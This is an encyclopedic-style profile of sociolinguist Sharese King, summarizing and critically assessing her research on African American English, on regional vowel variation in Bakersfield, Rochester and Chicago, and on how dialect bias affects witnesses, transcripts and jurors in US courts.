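# Sharese King: Sociolinguist of African American English

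## Education, early research and posts

Sharese King is a sociolinguist at the University of Chicago. She studies how African Americans speak, how listeners judge that speech, and how those judgements harm the speakers, especially in court. She and three co-authors published a 2024 paper in *Nature* on the prejudice in AI language models against an African American dialect.

King is an associate professor in the University of Chicago's Department of Linguistics, according to her department profile, *Sharese King*, though the biography on that page still gives her older title, Neubauer Family Assistant Professor. The profile lists her as on leave for the academic year 2026–27. Her residence as a visiting scholar at the American Bar Foundation, a Chicago institute for empirical research on law, runs from October 2026 through May 2027, according to the foundation's *The ABF Announces 2026–27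 Visiting Scholars* (2026).

King's promotion probably came between early 2025 and July 2026. The Orange County Superior Court's *Linguistics on Trial*, a flyer for a talk to Californian judges and lawyers, lists King as an assistant professor. The Daily Journal's *Orange County judges address linguistic bias in courtrooms* (2025) covered the event on 4 March 2025. The foundation's announcement of July 2026 gives the new title. Flyers often reuse old biographies, so the promotion could have come before 2025.

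King's curriculum vitae (2024) lists the rest of her education and posts. She earned a BA in linguistics from the University of Rochester in 2012, with a minor in American Sign Language, and went to Stanford on a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship. Her first conference work was outside sociolinguistics. She and Jeffrey Runner, a Rochester linguist, presented a study of how children interpret sentences such as "Ann drew herself and Beth did too", where they must work out whom Beth drew. Stanford awarded her an MA in 2014 and a PhD in 2018. She came to Chicago that year as a Provost's Postdoctoral Fellow and became Neubauer Family Assistant Professor in 2020. Since then she has led a federally funded study of speech in the Chicago area with the linguist Annette D'Onofrio, joined the editorial board of the *Journal of Sociolinguistics*, and advised the *Oxford Dictionary of African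 American English* on pronunciation.

King told The Stanford Daily that she chose linguistics because she had grown up fascinated by both writing and science, and the field let her study English with scientific methods (*Q&A with Sharese King on biases against African-American vernacular in criminal justice*, 2017).

### African American English and racialized speech

Sociolinguists study how language differs between groups of people and between situations, and what those differences mean to listeners. The differences can be very small. An American may say "working" or "workin'", and listeners can infer something from the choice about who is talking and how formal the occasion is. Sociolinguists record speech, count which forms each person uses, and run experiments on how listeners react.

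King mainly studies African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, chiefly the descendants of people enslaved in the United States. She cautions that some African Americans do not speak AAE and that some of its speakers are not Black. AAE is usually compared with Standardized American English (SAE), the variety expected in US schools and formal settings.

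Three sentences that King uses in teaching illustrate the grammar of AAE. "He be funny" means that he is usually funny. The bare "be" marks a habit, so the sentence does not describe someone who was funny only once. "He a delivery man" means that he is a delivery man. AAE speakers can leave out "is" here, much as Russian speakers do. "I been divorced him", with the stress on "been", means that the speaker divorced him a long time ago and is still divorced. A listener who takes this for a careless "I have been divorced" misses that the divorce happened long ago. Speakers share a fixed meaning for each form, which is what linguists mean when they call a variety systematic, as King and Rickford do in their 2023 article *Language on Trial*.

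AAE varies by region. The *Survey chapter* on African American English in the online *Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures* describes core patterns common to its varieties as well as local features: AAE in southwest Louisiana may share features with Louisiana Creole, and AAE in Appalachia shares some with the speech of surrounding parts of North Carolina.

The name for African American English has changed several times. As a guest on Illinois Public Media's *The Power and Complexity of African American Vernacular English*, King traced it from "Non-Standard Negro English" through "Ebonics" to "African American Language". "African American Vernacular English", or AAVE, is still common, and King used it in her early papers. Language Jones' *What's in a name?* explains why some linguists now drop "Vernacular". The word suggests casual speech, but the linguist Arthur Spears has argued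 that Black Americans also have a formal standard of their own, distinct from classroom English. The article gives the speeches of Martin Luther King Jr. as an example. Sharese King addressed the question of naming in a 2020 review article, "From African American Vernacular English to African American Language".

Her research also deals with racialized speech, speech that listeners assign to a racial category, rightly or wrongly. It only partly overlaps with AAE. Listeners may hear someone as Black because of a vowel or tone of voice, even when every sentence is in SAE. They may also attribute to AAE a pronunciation that white Americans use every day. One of King's first experiments focused on such a pronunciation.

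### The dissertation committee

King wrote her dissertation on the speech of African Americans in Rochester, New York. Penelope Eckert and John Rickford co-chaired her committee, which also included Robert Podesva and Meghan Sumner.

Eckert writes on her Stanford web page, *Penelope Eckert*, that the goal of her research is to understand "the social meaning of linguistic variation". Her method is ethnography, spending long periods in a community to observe how its members live and sort themselves. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences lists among her books *Jocks and Burnouts* (1989), an ethnography of a Midwestern high school. In *Three Waves of Variation Study*, Eckert (2012) recounts that early studies of variation established broad correlations between ways of speaking and categories such as class or ethnicity. Her own "third wave" approach focuses on how speakers use pronunciation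 to come across as a certain kind of person. King adopted both the fieldwork method and the theory, and used them in the Rochester study to examine which local social types people recognize and how each type sounds.

The legal side of King's work began with Rickford, one of the leading scholars of AAE. He emailed the department asking for help with a study of a witness's testimony, and King answered. She had already done so by early 2014, when she was a teaching assistant in his course on AAE. The study led to a prizewinning article that they wrote together.

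Podesva studied the vowels of inland California, where pronunciation differs between town and country people. King wrote a 2015 paper with him and Eckert on consonants in the same region. She also did fieldwork in Bakersfield, Sacramento and Humboldt County for Voices of California, a project that records English across the state, and based her own acoustic study of vowels in Bakersfield on the project's recordings.

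Sumner studies how listeners process speech. No two people pronounce a word in quite the same way, and in *The socially weighted encoding of spoken words*, Sumner, Kim and colleagues (2014) proposed that listeners extract both the word and social information about the talker from the sound at the same time. King's later experiments on how people judge Black voices, the first of which was with Sumner, belong to this line of research.

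### How a voice affects the recognition of words

King and Sumner (2014), in *Voices and Variants*, asked whether a pronunciation is easier to recognize in one person's voice than in another's. Many theories of speech perception at the time held that frequency was the main factor, so listeners should recognize a word faster the more often they have heard that pronunciation of it. The evidence was mixed. Americans nearly always pronounce "center" without its "t", yet in one earlier experiment listeners recognized the word more often with the "t".

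The study used two pronunciations. Speakers of every American dialect tend to drop the "d" in words like "friendly" ("frienly"). Pronouncing the "th" in words like "booth" as an "f" ("boof") is common in AAE but not in General American, the mainstream accent used for comparison. The two authors, both from Rochester, recorded all the words themselves. One speaks AAE and the other General American.

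Fifty-two residents and students in Palo Alto took part, none of them AAE speakers. On each trial, the listener heard a word, then saw a string of letters and decided as fast as possible whether it spelled a real word. People answer faster when they hear "friendly" just before seeing FRIENDLY than when they hear an unrelated word such as "passive". Psychologists call this speedup priming, and its size indicates how well the recording brought the word to mind. There were 88 test words among 264 fillers. Half of the listeners heard the standard pronunciations in the General American voice and the nonstandard ones in the AAE voice, and the other half heard the reverse.

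Overall, listeners answered equally fast after either voice, so the AAE voice alone did not slow them down. The pairing of voice and pronunciation mattered instead. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the voice had no effect; researchers conventionally want it below .05.

| Pronunciation | Voice that gave more priming | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "friendly" with the "d" | General American | .052 |
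| "booth" with "th" | General American | below .05 |
| "frienly" without the "d" | AAE | below .01 |
| "boof" | AAE | .07 |

General American speakers drop the "d" in "friendly" most of the time, so if frequency alone mattered, "frienly" should have worked best in both voices. But it worked clearly worse than the full form in the General American voice, and the two forms did not differ reliably in the AAE voice. King and Sumner speculate that listeners attribute nonstandard pronunciations to stigmatized dialects even when they use the same pronunciations themselves.

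The recording conditions may also explain part of this. Sumner had shown a year earlier that listeners recognize a reduced pronunciation well when the whole word sounds casual, and a single word read in a sound booth may sound too careful for a missing "d". But the AAE speaker was recorded under the same conditions, and the missing "d" did not hurt recognition of that speaker's words.

The evidence is still thin. Two of the four comparisons fall short of the usual significance threshold, and the tests treat every response as independent although each listener gave many, which makes low p-values more likely. Each dialect had only one speaker, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of AAE from the effect of one person's voice. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not measure how much AAE their listeners had heard before. The study makes it plausible that listeners form an expectation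 about a talker and that this expectation affects how they process words. The researchers did not ask listeners what they thought of the talker, a question King took up in later experiments.

### Vowels in Bakersfield

King next studied speakers rather than listeners, focusing on their vowels. English spelling is a poor guide to vowels, and pronunciation varies by accent, so linguists name each vowel after a keyword. TRAP is the vowel in words like "cat", however a person pronounces it, and BOUGHT is the vowel in words like "caught". Linguists use more than one set of keywords. Those in King's Bakersfield paper put every vowel between a "b" and a "t", so TRAP appears there as BAT.

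A vowel's sound depends largely on how high and how far forward the tongue is. Software can estimate both from a recording because they change the frequencies at which the mouth and throat resonate. King (2016), in *On Negotiating Racial and Regional Identities*, chose the TRAP vowel, as in "cat", because two known patterns move it in opposite directions. Among African Americans in many parts of the country, it moves up and forward, so "cat" sounds closer to "ket". In the vowel shift under way in California, it moves down and back, so "cat" sounds closer to "cot".

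Bakersfield is an inland city of about 350,000 people, 8 percent of them Black at the 2010 census. King analysed interviews that Voices of California recorded there with twelve African Americans between 2012 and 2014. The six women and six men ranged in age from their twenties to their seventies, and all had at least some college education. She compared them with 18 white residents from a related study.

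The TRAP vowel was backer, and so more Californian, among younger people than older people, among women than men, and among white speakers than Black speakers. Its height did not differ by age, gender or race. The age difference in backness also held among African Americans alone. Sociolinguists usually interpret such a pattern as change over time, since adults keep much of the accent they formed when young. If so, the vowel was shifting in the same direction among Black residents of Bakersfield as among white residents, but from a different starting point.

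The city's history may partly explain this. The older speakers had grown up in segregated districts, and one 68-year-old woman now lived in an area that had once excluded Black people. The younger speakers had grown up in mixed or mostly white neighborhoods and heard more of the Californian vowels.

King did not think exposure was the whole explanation, but her argument depends on one speaker, whom the paper calls Tiara. Tiara had the backest TRAP vowel of the twelve speakers, though she was 47 and not among the youngest. She identified strongly as African American and belonged to the Goth and punk scene. She had lived in Hollywood and still travelled to Los Angeles for events. Earlier research had linked a back TRAP with urban, coastal California, and King reads Tiara's vowel as part of an urban identity, in contrast to the "country girl" her relatives in Los Angeles had taken her for.

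Much of the earlier research asked whether African Americans adopt the local accent or resist it. King objects that this question assumes the local accent belongs to white people, so that a Black Californian who uses it seems to be imitating whiteness. She proposes that there is "more than one way to be local" in a region, and that Black residents help create a local way of speaking as well as adopting it.

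The age pattern is reasonable evidence that this vowel was available to both Black and white residents. The claim about identity is weaker, because Tiara had also grown up in neighborhoods with few other African Americans, and it is unclear whether her speech reflects the people she knew as a child or the scene she chose later. The interviewer's race also complicates the results, since people adjust their speech to their listener and not all of the interviewers were Black. King continued to study Bakersfield with the linguist Jeremy Calder, in papers on the vowel of "boot" (2020), how gender and race relate to the pronunciation of "s" (2022), and how speakers there combine race and place in one identity (2024).

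## Identity and vowels in Rochester, New York

For her dissertation, King returned to her home city, Rochester. The Bakersfield study had already led her to question whether local accents belong to white people. In Rochester she also challenged the assumption that AAE is a uniform variety.

That assumption goes back to early research on AAE. In 1972 the linguist William Labov wrote that most Black youth in the United States spoke a "relatively uniform dialect." He found it most consistent among 8- to 19-year-olds who took full part in the street culture of the inner cities. Labov acknowledged that the dialect could vary by region and social group, but sociolinguists didn't actively look for such differences until several decades later, according to ORAAL, a University of Oregon website on the language of African Americans.

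By the time King finished her dissertation, linguists had documented a good deal of regional variation. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *Regionalizing Race*, she complained that few of them had asked why African Americans' speech varies.

In her 2020 review article, King argues more broadly that linguists should give priority to the differences among Black speakers. A name for African American English can reflect what its speakers call themselves, how a linguist thinks it relates to English or to creole languages, or whose speech the linguist has studied. Labov used "Black English Vernacular" to mean the speech of Black teenagers in cities, a definition that makes other African Americans look like exceptions. King expects attention to these differences to improve theories of language change and broaden the public picture of Black life.

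King now prefers "African American Language", a label that covers everything African Americans speak. Because the label is so broad, linguists who study a form such as the habitual "be" still need a separate name for the variety that has it. King objects to treating that variety as the whole of Black speech, not to research on it.

### The Northern Cities Shift

The regional accent in Rochester comes from the Northern Cities Shift, a chain of vowel changes around the Great Lakes. In a chain shift, one vowel moves and a neighboring vowel takes its place.

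| Vowel | Direction in the shift |
|---|---|
| TRAP, as in "cat" | up and forward |
| the vowel in "cot" | forward |
| BOUGHT, as in "caught" | down and sometimes forward |

Linguists have mostly studied the shift in white speakers. They have typically described other groups by how closely those groups follow the white pattern, as D'Onofrio and Senko (2026) explain in *Demarcating place authenticity in the CHICAGO vowel*. The linguist Gerard Van Herk has argued that the shift spread as a symbolic form of white flight, in which white Northerners distanced themselves from the Southern vowels of Black migrants. King told the podcast The Vocal Fries that people associate pronunciations like "keat" for "cat" with white speakers in cities such as Rochester.

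The shift is now retreating in much of the region, as Kapner and Abtahian (2026) note in *The University Next Door*, a study of a Rochester neighborhood.

A vowel is "lower" when the tongue is lower in the mouth, which raises the vowel's first resonance, one of the frequencies that software measures. A person who pronounces "cat" close to "keat" has a high TRAP vowel, and so a low first resonance. The lower a person's TRAP vowel, the less "cat" sounds like "keat" and the less that person takes part in the shift.

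Similarly, the second resonance falls as the tongue moves back. Where the Northern Cities Shift changes the backness of BOUGHT, it moves the vowel forward, so a BOUGHT pronounced farther back also goes against the shift.

### Interviews and personae

King grew up in Rochester's inner city and attended its public schools. She recorded the interviews in 2016 and 2017. She found people through churches, activist groups, colleges and social media, and then through those people's acquaintances. Interviews typically lasted about an hour. She asked where people had grown up, who their friends were, how they would describe themselves, how the city had changed and whether they had an accent.

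King also studied how Black families came to live in Rochester. Residents told her that others said they sounded "country", and traced this to grandparents who had moved to Rochester for work around 1960. King said on The Vocal Fries that "country" can refer to a real Southern feature, such as pronouncing "sky" more like "skah". It can also mean only that Rochester does not sound like New York City.

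Rochester was severely segregated, and employers largely shut Black workers out until the mid-1960s. Its industry later declined. A 2023 ranking that King cites put the median income of Black residents at $31,920, less than half that of white residents.

King used this history and the interviews to identify personae. A persona is a recognizable local social type, such as the Valley Girl of Los Angeles, and people build it through clothes and activities as well as speech. It is much narrower than a category such as "African American", so it lets a linguist compare Black residents of the same city with one another. She described three in Rochester:

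- Mobile Black Professionals want to leave Rochester for work, often for larger cities in the South or West.
- Hood Kids identify with the poor Black neighborhoods where they grew up.
- Bikers appear in the abstract of a talk that King gave at Ohio State University, on how the three personae "recruit or reject" the vowels of the Northern Cities Shift.

To measure the vowels, King used software that aligned each recording with its transcript and marked where every vowel began and ended. She corrected the boundaries by hand for up to 25 examples of each vowel per speaker. She left out very short vowels and most vowels next to sounds such as "r", which change a vowel's quality. Because longer vocal tracts resonate at lower frequencies, she rescaled the results to each speaker's own range of vowels.

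### Two personae, two vowels

King reported the main results in her dissertation, *Exploring social and linguistic diversity across African Americans from Rochester, New York* (2018). Compared with other speakers in the community, Mobile Black Professionals had significantly lower TRAP vowels, and Hood Kids had significantly backer BOUGHT vowels.

In *Rethinking race and place*, King (2021) reports that the TRAP vowel was moving down and back among younger Black speakers in Rochester, the reverse of its movement in the Northern Cities Shift. Mobile Black Professionals led the change. King describes them as people who have reasons to look elsewhere because of the post-industrial economy. She concludes that linguists should not exclude "ethnic" speakers from the outset when studying how local sound changes progress or reverse.

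The result is good evidence for that conclusion, because a study of only white residents would have missed who was leading the change among Black residents. It is harder to establish what the change means to the speakers, since a raised TRAP is part of the Northern Cities Shift but is also common among African Americans in many other parts of the country. A young professional who lowers the vowel could be moving away from a Great Lakes accent, a widespread Black pronunciation, or both.

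### Claiming New York from 300 miles away

King returned to the Hood Kids in *In my hood* (2025) to explain why their BOUGHT vowel differs from that of other young Black people in Rochester. She argues that they draw on a Black persona from New York City, about 300 miles away.

King begins with clothes and words that the speakers could name themselves. Joseph, a 32-year-old who called himself a "regular city Hood Kid", listed white T-shirts, jeans, Timberland boots and fitted baseball caps. Timberland boots and Yankees caps are emblems of New York hip-hop. Participants also named words they associated with Black New Yorkers, such as "mad" for "very". Another man, Paul, said that after a week in New York City he came home "sounding like I was from the Bronx".

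The BOUGHT vowel is a well-known part of the New York City accent, in which "coffee" sounds like "cawffee". The linguist Kara Becker found that the high version of this vowel was becoming less common among white, Asian and Latino residents of the Lower East Side, while Black residents kept it. In a listening experiment, New Yorkers judged people who used it to be aloof and mean. King proposes that Hood Kids use a related pronunciation to sound tough, meaning resilient. Joseph, for example, had worked up to three jobs to get by.

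To test this, she compared 16 Black speakers aged 21 to 36. Seven had said they were Hood or had grown up in the Hood, and nine had not. She predicted that the Hood speakers' BOUGHT vowel would be closer to New York City speech than the others' was. The analysis covered 316 examples of the vowel and, unlike her 2014 word-recognition experiment, accounted for each speaker contributing many of them.

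Hood speakers' vowels were significantly further back (p < .001). They also tended to be higher, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .069). Joseph's BOUGHT vowel, for example, was higher and further back than that of Melanie, who said she had "lived up the street from the ghetto" but not in it. Both speakers still pronounced "caught" and "cot" differently.

The Rochester vowel only partly matches New York City's. The city's vowel is known for its height and final glide, whereas the Rochester vowel has little glide and the clearest difference is in backness. King replies that Hood Kids are adapting the New York vowel rather than copying it, so they can sound like Black people from New York State without pretending to come from the city. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because similarities and differences would both count in its favor.

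Other explanations do not involve New York City. King cites research by Eckert and by Teresa Pratt linking backer or higher vowels to negative emotion and toughness. If a backer vowel sounds tougher, Hood Kids could have adopted it independently. D'Onofrio and Senko found that Black women in Chicago had higher and backer BOUGHT vowels than white residents. Hood Kids may therefore be using a pronunciation common among Black speakers in the region, while their peers have moved closer to the local white pattern.

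A listening experiment in Rochester could help decide between these explanations. If listeners there heard a backer BOUGHT as tough but not as typical of New York, the case for a borrowed persona would weaken.

### Who decides who is a Hood Kid

The study had only seven Hood speakers, so one or two unusual people could affect the result considerably. King's ranking of average vowels shows one Hood speaker in the half where most of the non-Hood speakers fall. Gender and persona also overlapped, since five of the seven Hood speakers were men and six of the nine other speakers were women. (That makes eight men and eight women, although the article elsewhere gives nine men and seven women.) King included gender in her statistical model and found no effect, but a sample this small and uneven cannot separate gender from persona very well.

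The labels come partly from the speakers and partly from King. Joseph called himself a Hood Kid, but King also counted people as Hood if they said only that they had grown up in the Hood. Someone can come from a neighborhood without adopting its style, so for these speakers the label may reflect childhood poverty or place more than a chosen identity. The comparison group is also mixed. Melanie planned to leave Rochester within a few years, much like a Mobile Black Professional, so part of the contrast may come from people who are distancing themselves from the city.

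As a Black Rochesterian, King could recognize local distinctions that an outsider might miss, but she could also steer a conversation towards them. When Joseph and his friend Remy described how Hood Kids dress, the interviewer asked whether the style came from New York City. Remy answered that it was "just a New York thing". King emphasizes the missing word "City", which she reads as a claim that the style belongs to the whole state. But the interviewer had brought up New York City first. Paul's remark about the Bronx is better evidence that residents make the connection.

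King defends the approach as starting from distinctions residents themselves make, instead of assuming that race or region determines how they speak. She stresses that the Hood Kid does not stand for African Americans as a whole and that "no one linguistic variable is inherently Black". The Rochester findings support the modest version of her argument well. Young Black people from one city differ in their vowels, and the differences correspond to how they relate to the city. Her account of what each vowel means to its speakers is more speculative.

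### The Chicagoland Project

King is now working on similar questions in Chicago with Annette D'Onofrio of Northwestern University. According to Chicago magazine, their Chicagoland Language Project began in 2017, when King was still at Stanford, and D'Onofrio carried out its first interviews. In 2020 the National Science Foundation awarded D'Onofrio $231,537 for the project, according to her 2021 curriculum vitae, and King $107,810, according to King's.

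The first study covered 40 white residents of Beverly and Morgan Park, two neighborhoods on the Far Southwest Side that are unusually integrated for Chicago. D'Onofrio and Jaime Benheim found that the Northern Cities Shift was weaker among younger people. Residents associated the strongest accents with police officers, firefighters and tradesmen, and younger residents linked these workers to the era of white flight. Later work found that Black residents' vowels were less shifted to begin with but were also moving away from the shift.

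These findings support King's view that studies of local sound change should include Black speakers. They also suggest a limit to explanations based on personae. The shift is retreating in both Rochester and Beverly despite their different histories, so local identities may explain who leads the change in each place better than why it is happening across the region.

D'Onofrio and Senko, who cite King's 2021 article, later studied how 56 lifelong Chicagoans from the two neighborhoods pronounced the stressed vowel in "Chicago". Black women tended to use a vowel closer to the one in "cot", while white speakers, especially older men, used one closer to the vowel in "caught". Residents disagreed about which version was authentic, though they shared a positive attachment to their neighborhood. The sample included no Black men.

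King's own results from Chicago are at an earlier stage. Her August 2024 CV lists an article on Black and white residents' vowels, written with D'Onofrio and two others, that a journal had invited them to revise. In *How has the Black Chicago accent retained its Southern roots?* (2026), she told the Chicago Sun-Times that many of her Black interviewees drop the "r" in words like "car". She believes Southern features have survived because of segregation, continuing ties with relatives in the South and people's wish to sound like those they admire. Black Chicagoans may also have their own way of pronouncing "I" closer to "ah", but King said she had not yet measured these vowels with software.

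## Black speech in court and in the ears of listeners

Rachel Jeantel's testimony in a Florida murder trial drew King into legal research at Stanford. John Rickford had been writing blog posts about the case before he emailed the department. King told The Stanford Daily that she volunteered because she had seen how the public reacted to Jeantel. The project took about three years.

### The testimony of Rachel Jeantel

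On 26 February 2012, George Zimmerman, a neighborhood watch coordinator in Sanford, Florida, shot and killed Trayvon Martin, a Black 17-year-old walking back from a corner store. Rachel Jeantel, a close friend of Martin's, was on the phone with him until moments before he died. She was the prosecution's main witness and testified for nearly six hours over two days in June 2013, longer than any other witness. She said Martin was trying to get away from Zimmerman, which contradicted Zimmerman's story. The jury acquitted Zimmerman on 13 July 2013.

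Jeantel, then 19, spoke AAE on the stand, and online commenters called her an idiot who could barely speak English. In *Language and Linguistics on Trial*, Rickford and King (2016) examined nearly fifteen hours of recordings of her, including the testimony, pretrial questioning and a television interview. They counted how often she left out forms that SAE requires.

| Form | Example without it | How often Jeantel left it out |
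|---|---|---|
| "-s" on verbs | "It make him hungry" | 99% |
| Possessive "-s" | "his daddy fiancée house" | 95% |
| "is" and "are" | "he behind me" | 77% |
| Plural "-s" | "a couple second later" | 27% |

The pattern of Jeantel's dropped endings is better evidence that she was following the rules of AAE than the percentages alone, since a careless speaker might drop endings too. She kept the plural "-s" far more often than the other two endings, as did AAE speakers whom linguists had recorded in Harlem, Detroit and East Palo Alto. In "He by the area where his daddy fiancée house is", she leaves out the first "is" but keeps the last. AAE allows speakers to drop "is" in the middle of a clause but not at the end, a rule that William Labov had described in Harlem in the 1960s. She also kept "am", as AAE requires. She left out "is" and "are" far more often before a verb ending in "-ing" (82 percent)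 than before a noun phrase (40 percent), as other AAE speakers do.

Jeantel grew up in Miami with a Haitian mother and a Dominican father, and also speaks Haitian Creole and Spanish. Rickford and King suspect Haitian influence in a few phrases. When a defense lawyer asked before the trial whether she had a job, she answered "No, I live under my mother", meaning that her mother supported her, and he had to ask what she meant. But her grammar was mainly AAE.

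The counts leave little doubt that Jeantel's speech followed the rules of her dialect, but jurors who didn't know the dialect may still have found it confusing.

### Why the jury disregarded her

After the trial, a juror known as B37 told CNN that Jeantel was often hard to understand, used phrases the juror had never heard, and was not credible. Another juror, Maddy, told the lawyer Lisa Bloom that nobody had mentioned Jeantel in more than 16 hours of deliberation.

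The jurors had no transcript of the testimony, which is normal in US courts. They could have asked the court to read passages back, but someone closely involved in the case told Rickford and King that the jurors did not. When one juror interrupted Jeantel to check what she had said, the judge told the juror that she couldn't ask questions and should raise her hand if she didn't understand.

King told The Vocal Fries that people need to separate understanding a witness from believing the witness, because someone who is hard to follow may still be telling the truth. She suggested that without a transcript, jurors may remember the moments that confused or offended them better than the facts.

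Jeantel testified that Martin had called Zimmerman a "creepy-ass cracker", using a derogatory word for a white person. Maddy, a Puerto Rican juror, said that the phrase offended the other five jurors, all of them white, and that they were done with Jeantel once they heard it. Juror B37, however, thought that Martin probably had said it and that it wasn't really racial. She believed Jeantel about the insult but rejected her as a witness, which Rickford and King describe as selective hearing.

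The two linguists also considered causes other than dialect and prejudice. Jeantel blamed an underbite, but they and the specialists they consulted heard only slight effects from it. Someone involved in the trial said the courtroom had a high ceiling and terrible acoustics. The phonetician Mark Liberman measured a short sample and found she was about as loud as the prosecutor, though her voice had more of its energy at low frequencies, which he thought might matter.

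Unfamiliarity with AAE probably mattered. In the 1970s, Rickford tested whether people understood the stressed "been" of AAE, as in "She been married," which means that she has been married for a long time. On the first question, 23 of 25 Black participants answered correctly, compared with 8 of 25 white participants. Jeantel used the same construction in her pretrial deposition.

### Errors in the written record

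Misunderstandings can also enter transcripts. Rickford and King compared a recorded 2015 jail call by a Black suspect in the San Francisco Bay Area with the police transcript. The suspect said "I'm fitna be admitted", but the transcriber wrote "I'm fit to be admitted". "Fitna" is a variant of "finna", from "fixing to", and marks something about to happen, so the suspect's sentence meant "I'm about to be admitted".

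The mistake is easy to make because "fitna" sounds much like "fit to". It is also hard to catch, because the result is an ordinary English sentence and a reader has no reason to check the recording. In the workshop slides *African American English and the Legal Consequences of Speaking a Stigmatized Variety*, King (2024) explains that the mistake turns a statement about timing into one about consent. "Fit to be admitted" arguably suggests suitability more than consent, but the suspect expressed neither.

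Another error in the same transcript looks more dangerous. The suspect said "He come tell me bout I'm gonna take the TV", indignantly reporting what another person had said. The transcriber could not make out the opening and typed question marks in its place, leaving "I'm gonna take the TV", which reads like the suspect's own plan.

Rickford and King encouraged another team to measure how common such errors are. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) played recordings of everyday AAE to 27 Philadelphia court reporters, whose certification requires at least 95 percent accuracy. Although they had unlimited time to revise, the reporters transcribed only 59.5 percent of the utterances correctly and paraphrased only 33 percent correctly. A single wrong word made a whole transcribed utterance count as incorrect, so the 59.5 percent figure may exaggerate how far the reporters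 fell short of their certification standard. The paraphrase results are more worrying, because they suggest that the reporters often did not understand what they were transcribing.

The Jeantel article, which grew out of Rickford's 2016 presidential address to the Linguistic Society of America, won the society's 2017 award for the best paper in its journal, *Language*. King was a graduate student and had not planned to attend the conference, but her father was so excited that he bought her a ticket. She told The Stanford Daily that the award set a precedent for publishing more political work in such journals.

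### The alibi experiment

A single trial cannot show how much a witness's dialect mattered. The jurors heard Jeantel's AAE together with her voice, the words she quoted and a long cross-examination, and no jury heard the same testimony in SAE. Most of what is known about the jurors' reasoning comes from two of the six, who spoke after the trial. It is also unclear whether the jury would have convicted Zimmerman if they had believed her.

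Linguists can isolate the effect of dialect with the matched-guise technique, in which one person records the same content in two dialects and listeners judge the recordings without knowing that the speaker is the same. King gives the example of the linguist John Baugh, who telephoned landlords about advertised apartments, using the same opening sentence in AAE, Chicano English or SAE. In whiter neighborhoods, landlords were less likely to offer an appointment when he used AAE or Chicano English.

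King, Vaughn and Dunbar (2022), in *Dialect on Trial*, used the technique to study how people judge something like an alibi. A 32-year-old African American professor from California recorded a two-minute account of a man's weekend in both dialects. For example, the man "went to the grocery store" in the SAE version and "had went" in the AAE version. The researchers randomly assigned 116 undergraduates to hear one version and told them nothing about the speaker.

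Most of the students thought the professor was Black, working-class and without a college degree. Those who heard AAE were more likely to think he was Black, less educated and involved in a gang. But the two groups did not differ in how credible, trustworthy or working-class they found him.

In 2024, Dunbar, King and Vaughn published a second paper called *Dialect on Trial*. This time they told half of the listeners that the account was an alibi. When the speaker used AAE, listeners judged him to have a worse character and to be more prone to crime. They also considered him more stereotypically Black, less educated and of lower socioeconomic status.

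The papers' findings match on race, education and some link with crime, but differ on class. They are not fully independent, because the same team used the same design, probably the same recordings and perhaps some of the same listeners.

The 2022 study found no effect on credibility, which is important because B37 had said Jeantel wasn't credible. This may be because an account of an uneventful weekend gave the students little to disbelieve. However, in a 2019 experiment that King and Rickford cite, Courtney Kurinec and Charles Weaver found that jurors considered AAE-speaking witnesses and defendants less credible and returned more guilty verdicts. Together, these studies provide stronger support for the claim that AAE makes a man seem more criminal than for the claim that it makes him seem dishonest.

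Because some ratings did not differ, King and her colleagues question whether switching to SAE protects Black speakers. They suggest that listeners may apply stereotypes to any voice they hear as Black. This is plausible, but the 2022 experiment had only one speaker. To test the idea, researchers would need to compare him with a white man telling the same story in SAE. With one speaker, it is also hard to know whether listeners would react the same way to other voices, such as a young woman's.

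### Proposals for courts

Rickford and King ended their 2016 article with suggestions for action. In 2023 they described what happened when they tried to carry some of them out.

King and Rickford want jurors to receive transcripts that linguists have checked. King has been teaching court reporters in Minnesota about AAE, and the reporters pointed out that they would have to turn their notes into readable transcripts very quickly, which could delay deliberations. They also said they didn't know how to write AAE down. King and Rickford concluded that linguists may need to help develop a standard system for transcribing it.

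King and Rickford also want AAE speakers to have the option of an interpreter. US federal policy provides interpreters only for people who mainly speak a language other than English. England provides them for Jamaican Patois, and in one British case an interpreter caught a serious mistake by checking a transcript against the recording. A man had told the police that when he heard shots he dropped to the ground ("mi drap a groun") and ran, but the transcript had him dropping a gun. US authorities have also seen a need for translators, at least for investigations. In 2010 the Drug Enforcement Administration advertised for nine "Ebonics" translators to help with wiretaps. King told The Vocal Fries that an interpreter could also do harm by implying that a witness like Jeantel is not competent in English. This is one reason she and Rickford would leave the choice to the speaker.

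Their other proposals include:

- **Juries:** Courts should stop lawyers from excluding Black jurors, whose knowledge of AAE could help the jury. In one California case a prosecutor removed a potential juror who stressed the first syllable of "police", saying that it showed an "unfriendly feeling" towards officers. The pronunciation is a feature of AAE.
- **Experts:** Linguists should testify in cases that involve AAE. King thinks that the prosecution in the Zimmerman trial should have called one, and should have warned Jeantel how listeners might react to her.
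- **Teaching SAE:** Linguists should help AAE speakers learn SAE if they want to. King and Rickford acknowledge that this puts the burden on the people who suffer the prejudice, and that SAE would not shield them from racism.

Transcripts and interpreters would help jurors who cannot understand a witness, but they would probably do less to reduce prejudice. In the alibi experiments, listeners associated the AAE version with gangs or crime even though the story was simple and had few unfamiliar words.

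### Bias that never mentions race

King has also studied how lawyers and judges talk. In *Talk about Testimony* (2024), she and Samantha Jacobs, of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, discuss California's Racial Justice Act. The state passed the act in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The act prohibits judges, lawyers, police officers, expert witnesses and jurors from using racially discriminatory language against a defendant, whether or not they mean to discriminate. Federal law usually requires proof of purposeful discrimination, which is much harder to establish.

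King and Jacobs argue that courtroom language can invoke race without naming it. A prosecutor who keeps mentioning a defendant's muscular build, or contrasts it with the victim's small size, may be drawing on an old stereotype of Black men as brutes. Naming a housing project or Chicago's South Side can have a similar effect. King and Jacobs advise lawyers to watch for repetition. Once a witness has established someone's height or address, repeating it adds no information but may reinforce the stereotype, and a lawyer may have grounds to object.

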